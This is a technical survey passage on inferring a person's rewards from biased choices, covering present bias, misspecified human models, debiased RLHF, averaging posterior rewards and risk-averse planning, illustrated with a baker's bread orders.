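Here γ is the ordinary discount factor, and θ is a present-bias factor that reduces everything except the immediate reward. A person with θ = 1 has no present bias. If choices follow the softmax rule with β = 1, the odds of choosing an option over some reference option satisfy

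log(odds) = immediate reward + θγ × (extra future value)

The observer measures immediate rewards relative to the reference option, whose own reward is set to zero. The observer sees only the odds. Abbring and colleagues prove that for every pair of values of θ and γ, exactly one set of immediate rewards reproduces all the choices. This extends a result that Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002 for people without present bias.

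The standard solution is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that something affects a person's future rewards but not their immediate ones. For example, an option might have the same immediate reward in two situations, while its extra future value differs by 2. When the observer subtracts the log odds of choosing the option in one situation from the log odds in the other, the unknown immediate reward cancels out. If the odds are 3.5 times as high in the situation with the higher future value, the difference in log odds is about 1.25, so θγ is about 0.63. According to *Identifying the discount factor* (2020), without such restrictions, no data on choices and situations could contradict a model of this kind.

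This gives only the product of the two factors. A person with θ = 0.7 and γ = 0.9 gives the next period the same weight, 0.63, as a person with θ = 1 and γ = 0.63. But the first person gives the period after that a weight of 0.57, while the second gives it 0.40. The observer therefore needs at least three periods and a second restriction. The full calculation also has to include what the person expects to do in between. Abbring and colleagues' method works only for people who correctly foresee their own impatience.

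Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied the idea to women's decisions about mammograms. Nearly a quarter of the women were not having them as advised. A mammogram is unpleasant now and may prevent illness or death later. One of the exclusion variables was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70. This helps predict the woman's own future health, and Fang and Wang assume that it does not change how unpleasant the test is. They estimated a present-bias factor of 0.72 and found that women expected their future factor to be 0.99, so the women hardly foresaw their own impatience.

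Both assumptions behind these numbers are open to doubt. A woman who lost her mother young may find the test more frightening, which would change the immediate reward. The model also assumes that women know the true probabilities of illness and death. If a woman skips the test because she underestimates her risk, her mistake will show up in the estimates as a preference or as impatience.

Fang and Wang (2015) claimed that their restrictions identify the model for almost all possible data sets. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this claim is empty. "Almost all" allows exceptions that make up a negligible share of all conceivable data sets, and the data sets the model can produce are themselves a negligible share, so they could all be exceptions. They illustrate this with a toy model in which three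 measurements all equal the sum of two unknowns, like the baker's θ + z. The toy model satisfies Fang and Wang's definition of identification, yet no data could separate the unknowns.

The criticism does not show that the estimates for mammograms are wrong. Abbring and colleagues later found that two restrictions usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs of θ and γ, and they think Fang and Wang's model may be identified after all. But they also found that θ and γ are hard to estimate separately, because the two have nearly interchangeable effects on behaviour. The data therefore determine their product much more precisely than either factor.

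They suggest looking instead for behaviour that impatience explains directly, such as taking extra trouble to restrict one's own later choices, as Beth does when she detours around the donut store. An assistant might see such behaviour in a single task, whereas estimating odds requires observing many similar choices.

### Mistake or preference?

Christiano pointed out that even with a perfect account of how someone decides, the assistant would not know which parts to correct. If a woman skips a mammogram because the test is unpleasant, she may be making a mistake, or she may give the present more weight than a doctor would, and both explanations can fit everything she does.

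Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no observation can settle this, and connect the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. An assistant therefore needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Evidence from inside the person's head might help. If Alice the poker player were a computer program, her code might show whether she calls the bet because she calculates that she will probably win or because she judges from Bob's confidence that she will lose. But someone would still have to work out what the parts of the code mean, and doing the same for a human brain is much harder.

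Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid the question by defining a person's welfare in terms of their choices instead of hidden goals. Roughly, option x is better for someone than option y if they never choose y when x is available. If they choose x in some circumstances and y in others, the rule does not rank the two. Suppose someone chooses y a day ahead but x when the moment comes. One observer might trust the earlier choice because the person was not yet tempted, while another might trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

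An assistant that never overrules a choice can never correct a consistent error. If the baker orders 120 loaves every evening, the rule supports 120. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to disregard some choices, such as those made by someone who was confused or manipulated. The analyst could disregard the baker's orders because the baker misjudges demand, but would then again be deciding what counts as a mistake.

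One argument for letting outsiders make such decisions is that somebody has to. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something in front, so no arrangement is neutral, and she may as well choose the one that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". An assistant that has taken over the bakery also has to order some number of loaves, but ordering what the baker would have ordered is a fairly neutral option.

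Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea that inconsistent choices reveal mistakes that an outsider can remove. In a 1990 experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. In a 1998 field study, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. The choices conflict, but nothing makes the lower price or the healthier snack the right one. Infante and colleagues argue that to say what the person "really" wants, an economist has to imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside the person, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

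Defenders reply that reconstructing preferences does not require such an agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases the reconstruction on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on flawless reasoning. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't determine a correct price for the mug, because a person could make their attitudes consistent by changing either valuation to match the other.

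Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. People sometimes choose an expensive energy tariff when a cheaper one supplies the same energy, and it is reasonable to call that a mistake because the prices are facts. The baker's optimism is similar. Mean demand is 100 whatever she believes, so an outsider can correct her estimate without deciding how much she should mind a missed sale. Outsiders have much less basis for calling impatience or loss aversion a mistake, because there is no comparable fact to check.

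The assistant could ask the person, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable too. In a well-known puzzle, most people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These two preferences are inconsistent under the standard theory of rational choice, which doesn't specify which one should change. When Slovic and Tversky studied the puzzle in 1974, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their values, so how the assistant asks may influence whether someone calls their caution a mistake.

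## What a right or a wrong model of the person does to the inferred reward

Any assumption about how people err will be wrong for some people, so it matters how badly a wrong assumption distorts the inferred reward. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose biases and reward functions they had chosen. They gave the assistant the right model of the person in some cases and a wrong one in others.

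### How a bias can help

In the first tests, the assistant knew the person's bias exactly. Chan and colleagues generated 20 small tasks at random, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states each had a reward with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The assistant watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the exact posterior.

Every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the assistant inferred the reward function better than it did from a perfect planner, whom Chan and colleagues had expected to reveal the most. This advantage grew with the number of steps. After 30 steps, the assistant inferred the reward best from a strong optimist (θ = 3.16), then from a person who treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then from one who makes softmax choices with β = 10. Many other strengths, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse.

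The results were similar on a 5-by-5 grid of ice with two rewards and some holes, where a person sometimes slips sideways. In some squares near a hole, a perfect planner moves away from the hole whatever the two rewards are worth, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the assistant can tell which reward is larger.

In the third test, a driving task, the driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are travelling more slowly than the driver would like. The assistant has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. One who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but otherwise leaves the road to overtake the car in front. The short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore depends much more on the reward.

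| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Score of a plan based on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.86 |

The probabilities in the table are converted from Chan and colleagues' own measure, the average logarithm of the probability given to the true weight. Guessing among four weights would give 25%, so the assistant learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. The last two columns come from a different method, which looks for a single best reward function. Its search started from the true one, which probably flatters the results. (Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so even the most far-sighted driver looked only 0.7 seconds ahead.)

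Chan and colleagues explain the effect with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(ω; π) = H(ω) − H(ω | π)

H(ω) is the assistant's uncertainty about the reward parameters at the start, and H(ω | π) is its uncertainty once it knows the person's whole policy π. Suppose one action is worth ω, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A perfect planner always takes the first action, so the policy is the same for every ω and the mutual information, H(ω) − H(ω | π), is zero. A person who makes softmax choices with β = 1 takes the first action 73% of the time if ω = 1, 88% if ω = 2 and 95% if ω = 3. Every value of ω gives a different policy, so the assistant can work out ω exactly from the policy.

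This proof assumes that the assistant knows the whole policy, but an assistant that watches the start of a task sees only a few actions. The person slips about once in 149 choices if ω is 5 and about once in 404 if ω is 6, so the assistant could almost never distinguish the two values from thirty choices.

The extra information may also be useless. In the last row of the driving table, the inferred reward barely resembles the true one, yet a plan based on it still scores 0.86, on a scale where 1 is the best possible drive and 0 is driving straight at constant speed. If the best way to finish a task is the same under every candidate reward function, the assistant doesn't need to know which is true. A revealing bias helps when the candidates call for the same early steps but different later ones, because the assistant has to take the later steps.

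### What happens when the model leaves the bias out

Chan and colleagues then had the assistant assume softmax choice with β = 10, whatever the simulated person's real bias was. This hurt the inference far more than any of the biases had when the assistant knew about them. The posterior could even be worse than the prior, in which case the assistant would have done better to ignore the person's actions.

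Evidence can make the assistant confident in a wrong answer if its model of the person is wrong. In one gridworld example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of the grid because the one at the top is more than four steps away. An assistant that assumes softmax choice concludes that the bottom reward cannot be worth much less than the top one. The path doesn't support that conclusion, because this person would have taken it even if the top reward were worth far more.

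The baker example shows the same effect. Suppose she really is an optimist with θ = 1 who minds a missed sale as much as a leftover loaf (l = 1). She orders 120 loaves when 100 would be best. The assistant assumes a value for θ, infers l from her order and then places its own order. For comparison, another assistant ignores her order and uses a prior in which l is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5.3.

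| Optimism the assistant assumes | Inferred cost of a missed sale | Loaves the assistant orders | Her average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (no bias) | 5.3 | 120 | 23.3 |
| θ = 0.5 | 2.2 | 110 | 17.9 |
| θ = 1 (correct) | 1 | 100 | 16.0 |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.4 | 90 | 17.9 |
| θ = 2.5 | 0.07 | 70 | 31.2 |
| Ignores her order | 3.1 (average of the prior) | 114 | 19.7 |

Assuming she has no bias leaves her worse off than ignoring her order. An assistant that knows she is an optimist but misjudges the strength of her optimism by half, in either direction, does better than either of these approaches. Overcorrecting is still risky, and at θ = 2.5 it is worse than assuming no bias.

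Chan and colleagues found much the same in their random tasks. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength led to much better inference than assuming softmax choice. Even an assistant that got the type wrong, mistaking a limited planning horizon for steep discounting or the reverse, did better than one that assumed softmax choice.

These results all come from simulated people in small tasks, and the size of the effect may differ for real people. In Kim and colleagues' study of real pedestrians and drivers, modelling limited foresight changed the inferred rewards only moderately.

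### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) argue in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how well a model predicts a person's next actions can be a very poor test of whether it has inferred the right reward. Their example is someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but small errors elsewhere in it could easily bring its accuracy below 99%.

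Suppose the first program gives a 99% probability to the boring task every day, and therefore 1% to what actually happens on day 100. The second program includes the goal but underestimates the person's discipline, and gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 90%. Over the 100 days, the first program makes the person's behaviour about 140 times as probable as the second does, so it will have the higher posterior probability unless the prior is strongly against it. If the handover comes before day 100, the assistant won't see the one day that counts against the first program, which is the wrong explanation.

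Steinhardt and Evans also simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One program modeled her as a perfect planner apart from random slips. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. An assistant that took over at that point would have dropped the task. When Alice did the work on day nine, the program's estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because it now attributed all her behavior to randomness. A second program, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

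A correct understanding of someone's goal may not improve predictions of the details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to object that it should, but they point out that a similar expectation had failed in the study of language. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet programs that treated them as chains of words had predicted the next word better. In Shah and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the version of their method that predicted behaviour better was also the one that inferred useless rewards. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100, but this requires knowing which predictions those are.

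### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate derived which mistakes in the model leave the inferred reward usable. Let f be the rule the assistant assumes the person uses to turn a reward function into a policy, and let g be the rule the person actually uses. The assistant sees the policy g(R), where R is the true reward function, and infers some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the assistant would infer a reward function equivalent to R if f were the true rule.

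"Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, or only that they have the same best policies. A model that assumes perfect planning tolerates no errors under either meaning. A softmax model tolerates only a wrong β if the whole ranking has to be right. If only the best policies have to be right, the person can slip in any pattern, provided that in every state they take every action sometimes and the best action most often. Ordinary carelessness usually meets this condition, but a systematic bias breaks it whenever it makes a worse action the person's most frequent choice, as optimism does for the baker.

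Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors and transition probabilities are much less encouraging. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank every policy in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the two are nearly unrelated. If the assistant is wrong by any amount about the person's discount factor or the transition probabilities, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. This holds for all the standard models, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next. The result on distances first appeared in their conference paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

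Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can matter. Suppose a person discounts with γ = 0.90, while the assistant believes that they use 0.91 and plans with 0.91 itself. Most rewards in the task are around 1, but this person gets a reward of 900 for entering a certain room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.90, the later penalty is worth exactly −900 on entry, so the person acts like someone who doesn't care about the room. With γ = 0.91, it is worth −910, so a visit has a net value of −10, which outweighs most other rewards in the task. The assistant would infer the same reward function for this person and for someone indifferent to the room. If 0.91 is the right factor to plan with, that function must be wrong for at least one of them.

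Few people have rewards like these. The theorem proves that some reward function leads to a large error, but not that typical ones do. Skalse and Abate say that most of their analysis still holds if the assistant starts with some knowledge of the reward function, but whether it does depends on how much the assistant knows. The baker's assistant knows everything except one number. If it assumes θ = 0.9 when the true value is 1, it orders 102 loaves instead of 100, which costs her less than 0.1 a day.

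They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to the largest possible error in the reward. This matters because an assistant always has to estimate the policy from a limited number of actions. But they point out that their proof relies on reward functions very close to zero. These belong to people who barely care what happens and therefore have little to lose if the assistant gets the reward wrong.

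### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan report a pessimistic result and a reassuring one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). The pessimistic result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any model of the person and any record of actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward parameters the assistant gets badly wrong.

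In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with ω near 0 like low numbers, and people with ω near 1 like high ones. This person has ω near 0 but also greatly overvalues numbers extremely close to 1. That range is so narrow that they seldom pick from it, so their overall behaviour is almost the same as the model's. But if the assistant sees them pick 1, it concludes that ω is near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the example places the bias exactly on the actions that the assistant happened to record.

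The reassuring result is a limit on the average squared error in ω:

average of (inferred ω − true ω)² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average gap between the person's real behaviour and the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The number c is larger when action probabilities respond more sharply to ω. The result requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task where this fails, because going up is best when ω is low or high but not when it is in between.

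They also show that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the transition probabilities. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the limit can be too loose to guarantee anything. One of their gridworlds has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a true discount factor of 0.98. If the person uses 0.97, their limit on D is 500. The unknown reward in that task lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error could not exceed 9 anyway.

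Their 2022 simulations included people who underestimated randomness, discounted too steeply, misjudged the power of a spacecraft's engines or were still learning the task. In each case, a small gap between the person and the model went with a small error in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The assistant then inferred the position of the landing pad from the program's flights, using models that ranged from near-optimal flying to the program itself. The error shrank without sudden jumps as the model got closer to the program. This is encouraging, but the last model was exactly right because it was the program itself, and the assistant had only one number to infer.

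The two papers differ mainly in which reward functions they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that the reward function has a known form and that exactly one setting of ω fits the person's behaviour best. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and look for the worst case. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, since two sets of parameters can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that many reward functions usually fit equally well, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds.

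De Peuter and Kaski's stock-keeping assistant has only four reward parameters to infer, so its situation is closer to the one Hong and colleagues describe. But it also has to infer θ, and the baker's exact tie shows that this alone can make many settings fit equally well. When that happens, the reassuring result no longer applies.

### Giving less weight to suspect choices

If modelling a bias is too difficult, an assistant could instead give less weight to the choices that the bias may have affected. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by changing β from one choice to the next. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models using people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method assumes softmax choice with a fixed β. In their version, another language model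 acts as a judge and estimates the probability d that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The formula for β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − d)))

Here t is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. For example, with k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with d = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with d = 0.9 gets 0.02. A choice with a β close to 0 has almost no effect on what the program infers.

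Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated choices that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the varying β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Training with a fixed β lowered that rate to about 1.8%. Other fixed values didn't help, because changing the value only rescales the inferred reward. The biased answer was the most frequent choice, and Skalse and Abate show that reward inference that assumes softmax choice fails in this situation.

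The method works only if the judge can recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also needed some questions with known answers to choose k and t, and to reverse the judge's verdicts on types of bias where they were consistently wrong.

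An assistant watching someone work would find this much harder. In one well-known puzzle, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda and say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. An observer can recognise this as a mistake without knowing anything about them, because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. But nobody can tell whether the baker's order of 120 loaves is biased without knowing how much the baker minds a missed sale, which is what the assistant is trying to find out.

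Lowering β also discards information that the assistant could learn from biased choices if it modelled the bias correctly. If the bias affects every choice, hardly any evidence is left. An assistant that distrusted all the baker's orders would rely on its prior and order 114 loaves. That is better for her than assuming she has no bias, but worse than assuming she is half as optimistic as she really is.

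Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which of people's stated preferences to believe. They defend the approach by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

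## From the inferred reward to acting in the person's place

At the handover, the assistant has many candidate explanations of the person's actions, but it can follow only one plan. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant adds up the probabilities of all the explanations that share the same ω, whatever their θ, and plans in the real task for the average reward function. If the baker's assistant considers explanations A and B equally likely, it treats a missed sale as equally likely to cost her 1 or 5.3, and it uses the true mean demand of 100 loaves in both cases.

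The assistant only approximates the best policy. It simulates a million possible futures, looking at most four steps ahead in stock-keeping, while the simulated stock manager looks at most two steps ahead. So if the assistant does better than the manager, part of the improvement may come from searching deeper rather than from dropping the manager's optimism or pessimism.

### Why the average is enough

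Take any fixed policy π, and let d(s, a) be the number of times it can expect to take action a in state s, with later times discounted. This number depends on the policy and on how the world responds, but not on the reward function. The policy's expected return is

V(π, ω) = Σ d(s, a) × r(s, a; ω)

The return is linear in the reward, so averaging over the assistant's probabilities for ω gives

average of V(π, ω) = Σ d(s, a) × average of r(s, a; ω)

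The right-hand side is what π would earn if the average reward function were the true one. The best policy for the average reward therefore has the highest expected return. It also has the lowest expected regret, because regret compares the policy with the best possible one for each ω, whose return doesn't depend on what the assistant does. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that it still holds when the assistant moves to a new environment or has to keep within a budget.

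The assistant has to average the reward function itself, and not the parameters inside it. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated tourist scores a trip by multiplying two numbers, one for enjoyment and one for cost. The cost score falls from 1 to 0 as the total admission price passes the tourist's limit. Suppose the limit is either 100 or 180, with equal probability. An assistant that averaged the limits would get 140 and give a trip costing 120 a cost score of 0.98. But a tourist with the lower limit would score it 0.02 and one with the higher limit 1.00, so the correct average is 0.51. (For the baker it makes no difference, because her costs are linear in l, the cost of a missed sale.)

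The derivation also assumes that the assistant knows how the world responds. If the baker might be ordering 120 loaves because demand really has risen, the demand and the reward function both vary from one explanation to the next, so the assistant can't average them separately.

Finally, the assistant must expect to learn nothing more. If it could still learn, it might do better to start with an action it can learn from, even if that action earns less reward. In "IRL + automation" it can't learn after the handover, because it no longer sees the person's choices or rewards. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that, for people of limited rationality, an assistant that might hand control back needs to keep track of its uncertainty.

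### The average depends on the units

So far a leftover loaf has cost 1 under both explanations, which makes the average cost of a missed sale 3.15, and the assistant orders 114 loaves. But only the ratio of the two costs affects what the baker does, so we could also scale each explanation to make the costs add up to 1. Both costs are then 0.5 under A, while under B a leftover loaf costs 0.16 and a missed sale costs 0.84. The averages are 0.33 for a leftover loaf and 0.67 for a missed sale, and the assistant orders 109 loaves. If we instead set the cost of a missed sale to 1 under both explanations, it orders 106.

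The table gives the baker's average daily cost for each order, counting a leftover loaf as 1.

| Loaves ordered | Cost if A is true | Cost if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (best under A) | 16.0 | 50.3 |
| 106 | 16.7 | 39.6 |
| 109 | 17.5 | 35.9 |
| 114 | 19.7 | 32.0 |
| 120 (best under B) | 23.3 | 30.5 |

The units determine how much each explanation counts. Making the costs add up to 1 divides everything by 2 under A and by 6.3 under B, so B has less than a third of its former weight relative to A. Ramachandran and Amir point out that multiplying the rewards by a constant after averaging is harmless. The problem comes from multiplying the candidate rewards by different constants before averaging.

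The assistant can't tell from the baker's behaviour which units are right unless she makes mistakes and it already knows β. In the day trip, De Peuter and Kaski's assistant assumes that β is 2 for everyone, although the simulated tourists' values range from 1 to 4, so it can confuse a careful tourist with one who has more at stake.

Something that is worth the same under every explanation would settle it. If a leftover loaf costs the baker only its ingredients, it is equally bad for her under A and B, and 114 is the right order. But if A is true, she may mind leftovers as much as missed sales because she hates waste. A leftover loaf would then be worse for her under A than under B, and the assistant should order fewer than 114. In stock-keeping, De Peuter and Kaski fix the profit on one of the three products at 1, which works if that profit matters equally to every manager.

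The assistant could avoid averaging by acting on the single most probable explanation, which *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) mentions as a common alternative. This is risky when two explanations are almost equally likely. If A had a probability of 51%, the assistant would order 100 loaves, which would cost the baker 50.3 a day if B were true.

The problem gets worse when the assistant knows little about the form of the reward function. The rewards that fit a person's behaviour have no upper limit, so the assistant can't treat them all as equally likely without setting bounds. A common choice is to let every reward lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this choice makes some policies more probable than others before the assistant has seen anything. They propose different bounds that make all policies equally probable.

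With those bounds, and a person assumed to act optimally, the average reward in every state the person visited is 1 for the action they took and 0 for any other. This is the reward function from one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which the baker wants only to order 120 loaves. In small simulations, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effects of the movement actions, so that "left" moved right, and planning for the average reward still produced a policy aimed at repeating the demonstrated actions. An assistant that starts with this little knowledge ends up copying the person, which inferring a reward was supposed to prevent.

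### When to take over

Watching for longer usually costs the person something, because they make mistakes that the assistant might have avoided. It helps only if it changes what the assistant does later. If the baker never slips, her orders don't change the odds between A and B. At even odds, her own order of 120 costs her 26.9 a day on average and the assistant's order of 114 costs 25.9, so the assistant should take over at once. (These figures again count a leftover loaf as 1.)

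The decision is harder if she slips, choosing among 110, 120 and 130 loaves with β = 0.5 as before. Her average cost is then 27.6, so each evening of watching costs 1.7 more than letting the assistant order 114. Knowing which explanation is true would reduce the assistant's average cost from 25.9 to 23.2, saving about 2.6 a day. But the assistant needs roughly 30 evenings to become 95% sure, which adds a little over 50 to the total cost. Even if the assistant were then completely certain, it would need about 20 more days to recover that amount. Waiting 30 evenings is therefore better than taking over immediately only if the task lasts longer than about 50 days.

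This calculation changes if the assistant can start again. In the day trip, De Peuter and Kaski's assistant discards the tourist's partial plan and begins with an empty one. Only the final trip counts and changing the plan carries no penalty, so the tourist's early mistakes do no lasting harm, and the only drawback of watching is the tourist's effort. Starting again also avoids the effects of the anchoring bias, which may have led the tourist to build the whole trip around one neighbourhood.

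In stock-keeping, the assistant inherits the manager's stock and can't undo losses from the early steps. The business can produce at most 12 units per step, and demand is sometimes higher than that. If a pessimistic manager has stored nothing and customers will want 15 units in the next step, the assistant will miss at least three sales whatever it does. An optimistic manager may leave surplus stock that costs money to store until it sells. A later handover gives the assistant more evidence, but fewer steps to use it and possibly a worse starting position.

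### What the early steps leave unknown

The person's first actions may depend on only part of what they want. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated manager plans as if demand for each product were a single known number. A manager who expects to sell exactly four units will usually make four, whether a missed sale would cost a little or a lot. The costs affect the manager's choices mainly when there isn't enough capacity, and the manager has to decide which product to go without or whether to produce some stock in advance. (They also have some effect through slips, and through rounding, since the manager can produce only multiples of two.)

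The assistant plans for the whole range of possible demand, so at every step it has to weigh the cost of a missed sale against the cost of storage to decide how much spare stock to hold. But the manager's simplified view of demand, which the assistant is supposed to correct, also makes those costs hard to infer from the manager's actions. If the first ten steps are quiet, the assistant may have to rely mostly on its prior for both costs.

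*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar gap with a small grid in which the assistant knows the reward of every square except one. Before the demonstration, it expects that square to be worth −1, with a standard deviation of 10. It then sees a simulated expert walk to the goal once. From the bottom right corner, the assistant could cross the unknown square to reach the goal quickly, or go round it. The demonstration is consistent with either route being the best. Planning for the average reward, the assistant values crossing at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crosses.

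More generally, the further the later stages differ from what the assistant has seen, the less a good fit to the early actions guarantees. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit on the regret of a policy planned with a reward function learned elsewhere. The limit is the error in the estimated values times a factor that grows in proportion to

√κ / (1 − γ)

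Here κ measures coverage, as the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a situation and how much weight that situation had when the error was measured. If the best policy visits a situation that had no weight, κ is infinite and the limit guarantees nothing. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes rewards count about ten times as far into the future, and it makes the limit ten times as high if nothing else changes. The actual regret may be far below the limit.

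One remedy is to let the learner choose the conditions in which an expert demonstrates a task. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this so that a few demonstrations reveal a reward function that remains useful when conditions change. The assistant in "IRL + automation" can't choose the conditions, but it can at least avoid reading too much into a few actions. In Bajgar and colleagues' simulated grids, a learner with few demonstrations did better when it assumed that the expert was less reliable than they really were.

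### Planning cautiously

Planning for the average treats a plan that is certain to score 50 the same as one that is equally likely to score 0 or 100. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right attitude to risk depends on the task. A self-driving car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can usually carry on. They choose the policy that maximises

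λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR)

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst cases, such as the worst 10% of the posterior. The assistant plans for the average reward as before when λ = 1, and considers only the worst cases when λ = 0. Brown and colleagues warn that too much caution can produce absurd behaviour, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

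Caution matters most when there is little evidence. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an example with a single demonstration on a grid of red and white squares. According to the most likely reward function, red squares are only slightly worse than white ones. A policy that limits its possible losses avoids red squares anyway, because they could be much worse.

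A stricter approach ignores the probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the plan whose largest possible loss is smallest. If loss means regret, the baker's assistant orders 112 loaves, which costs her at most 2.8 a day more than the best order under either A or B. They call this loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. If it is too high, the assistant should look for more evidence before acting. If the baker never slips, more evenings of watching would leave the loss at 2.8, so the assistant would need a different kind of evidence, such as her response to a new contract. The drawback of ignoring the probabilities is that the assistant would still order 112 if it were 99% sure of B.

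Caution doesn't remove the problem of units, and can make it worse:

| What the assistant tries to achieve | Order if a leftover loaf costs 1 | Order if the two costs add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 114 | 109 |
| Lowest cost in the worst case | 120 | 100 |
| Lowest regret in the worst case | 112 | 109 |
| Never doing worse than the baker would | 120 | 120 |

With two equally likely explanations, the worst 10% of cases all come from whichever one makes the order cost more, so planning for CVaR alone gives the second row. When a leftover loaf costs 1, every order costs more under B than under A, so the assistant plans as though B were certain. When the costs add up to 1, an order of 100 costs the same under both explanations, and any other order costs more under A. Changing the units therefore moves the cautious assistant from the best order under B to the best order under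 A.

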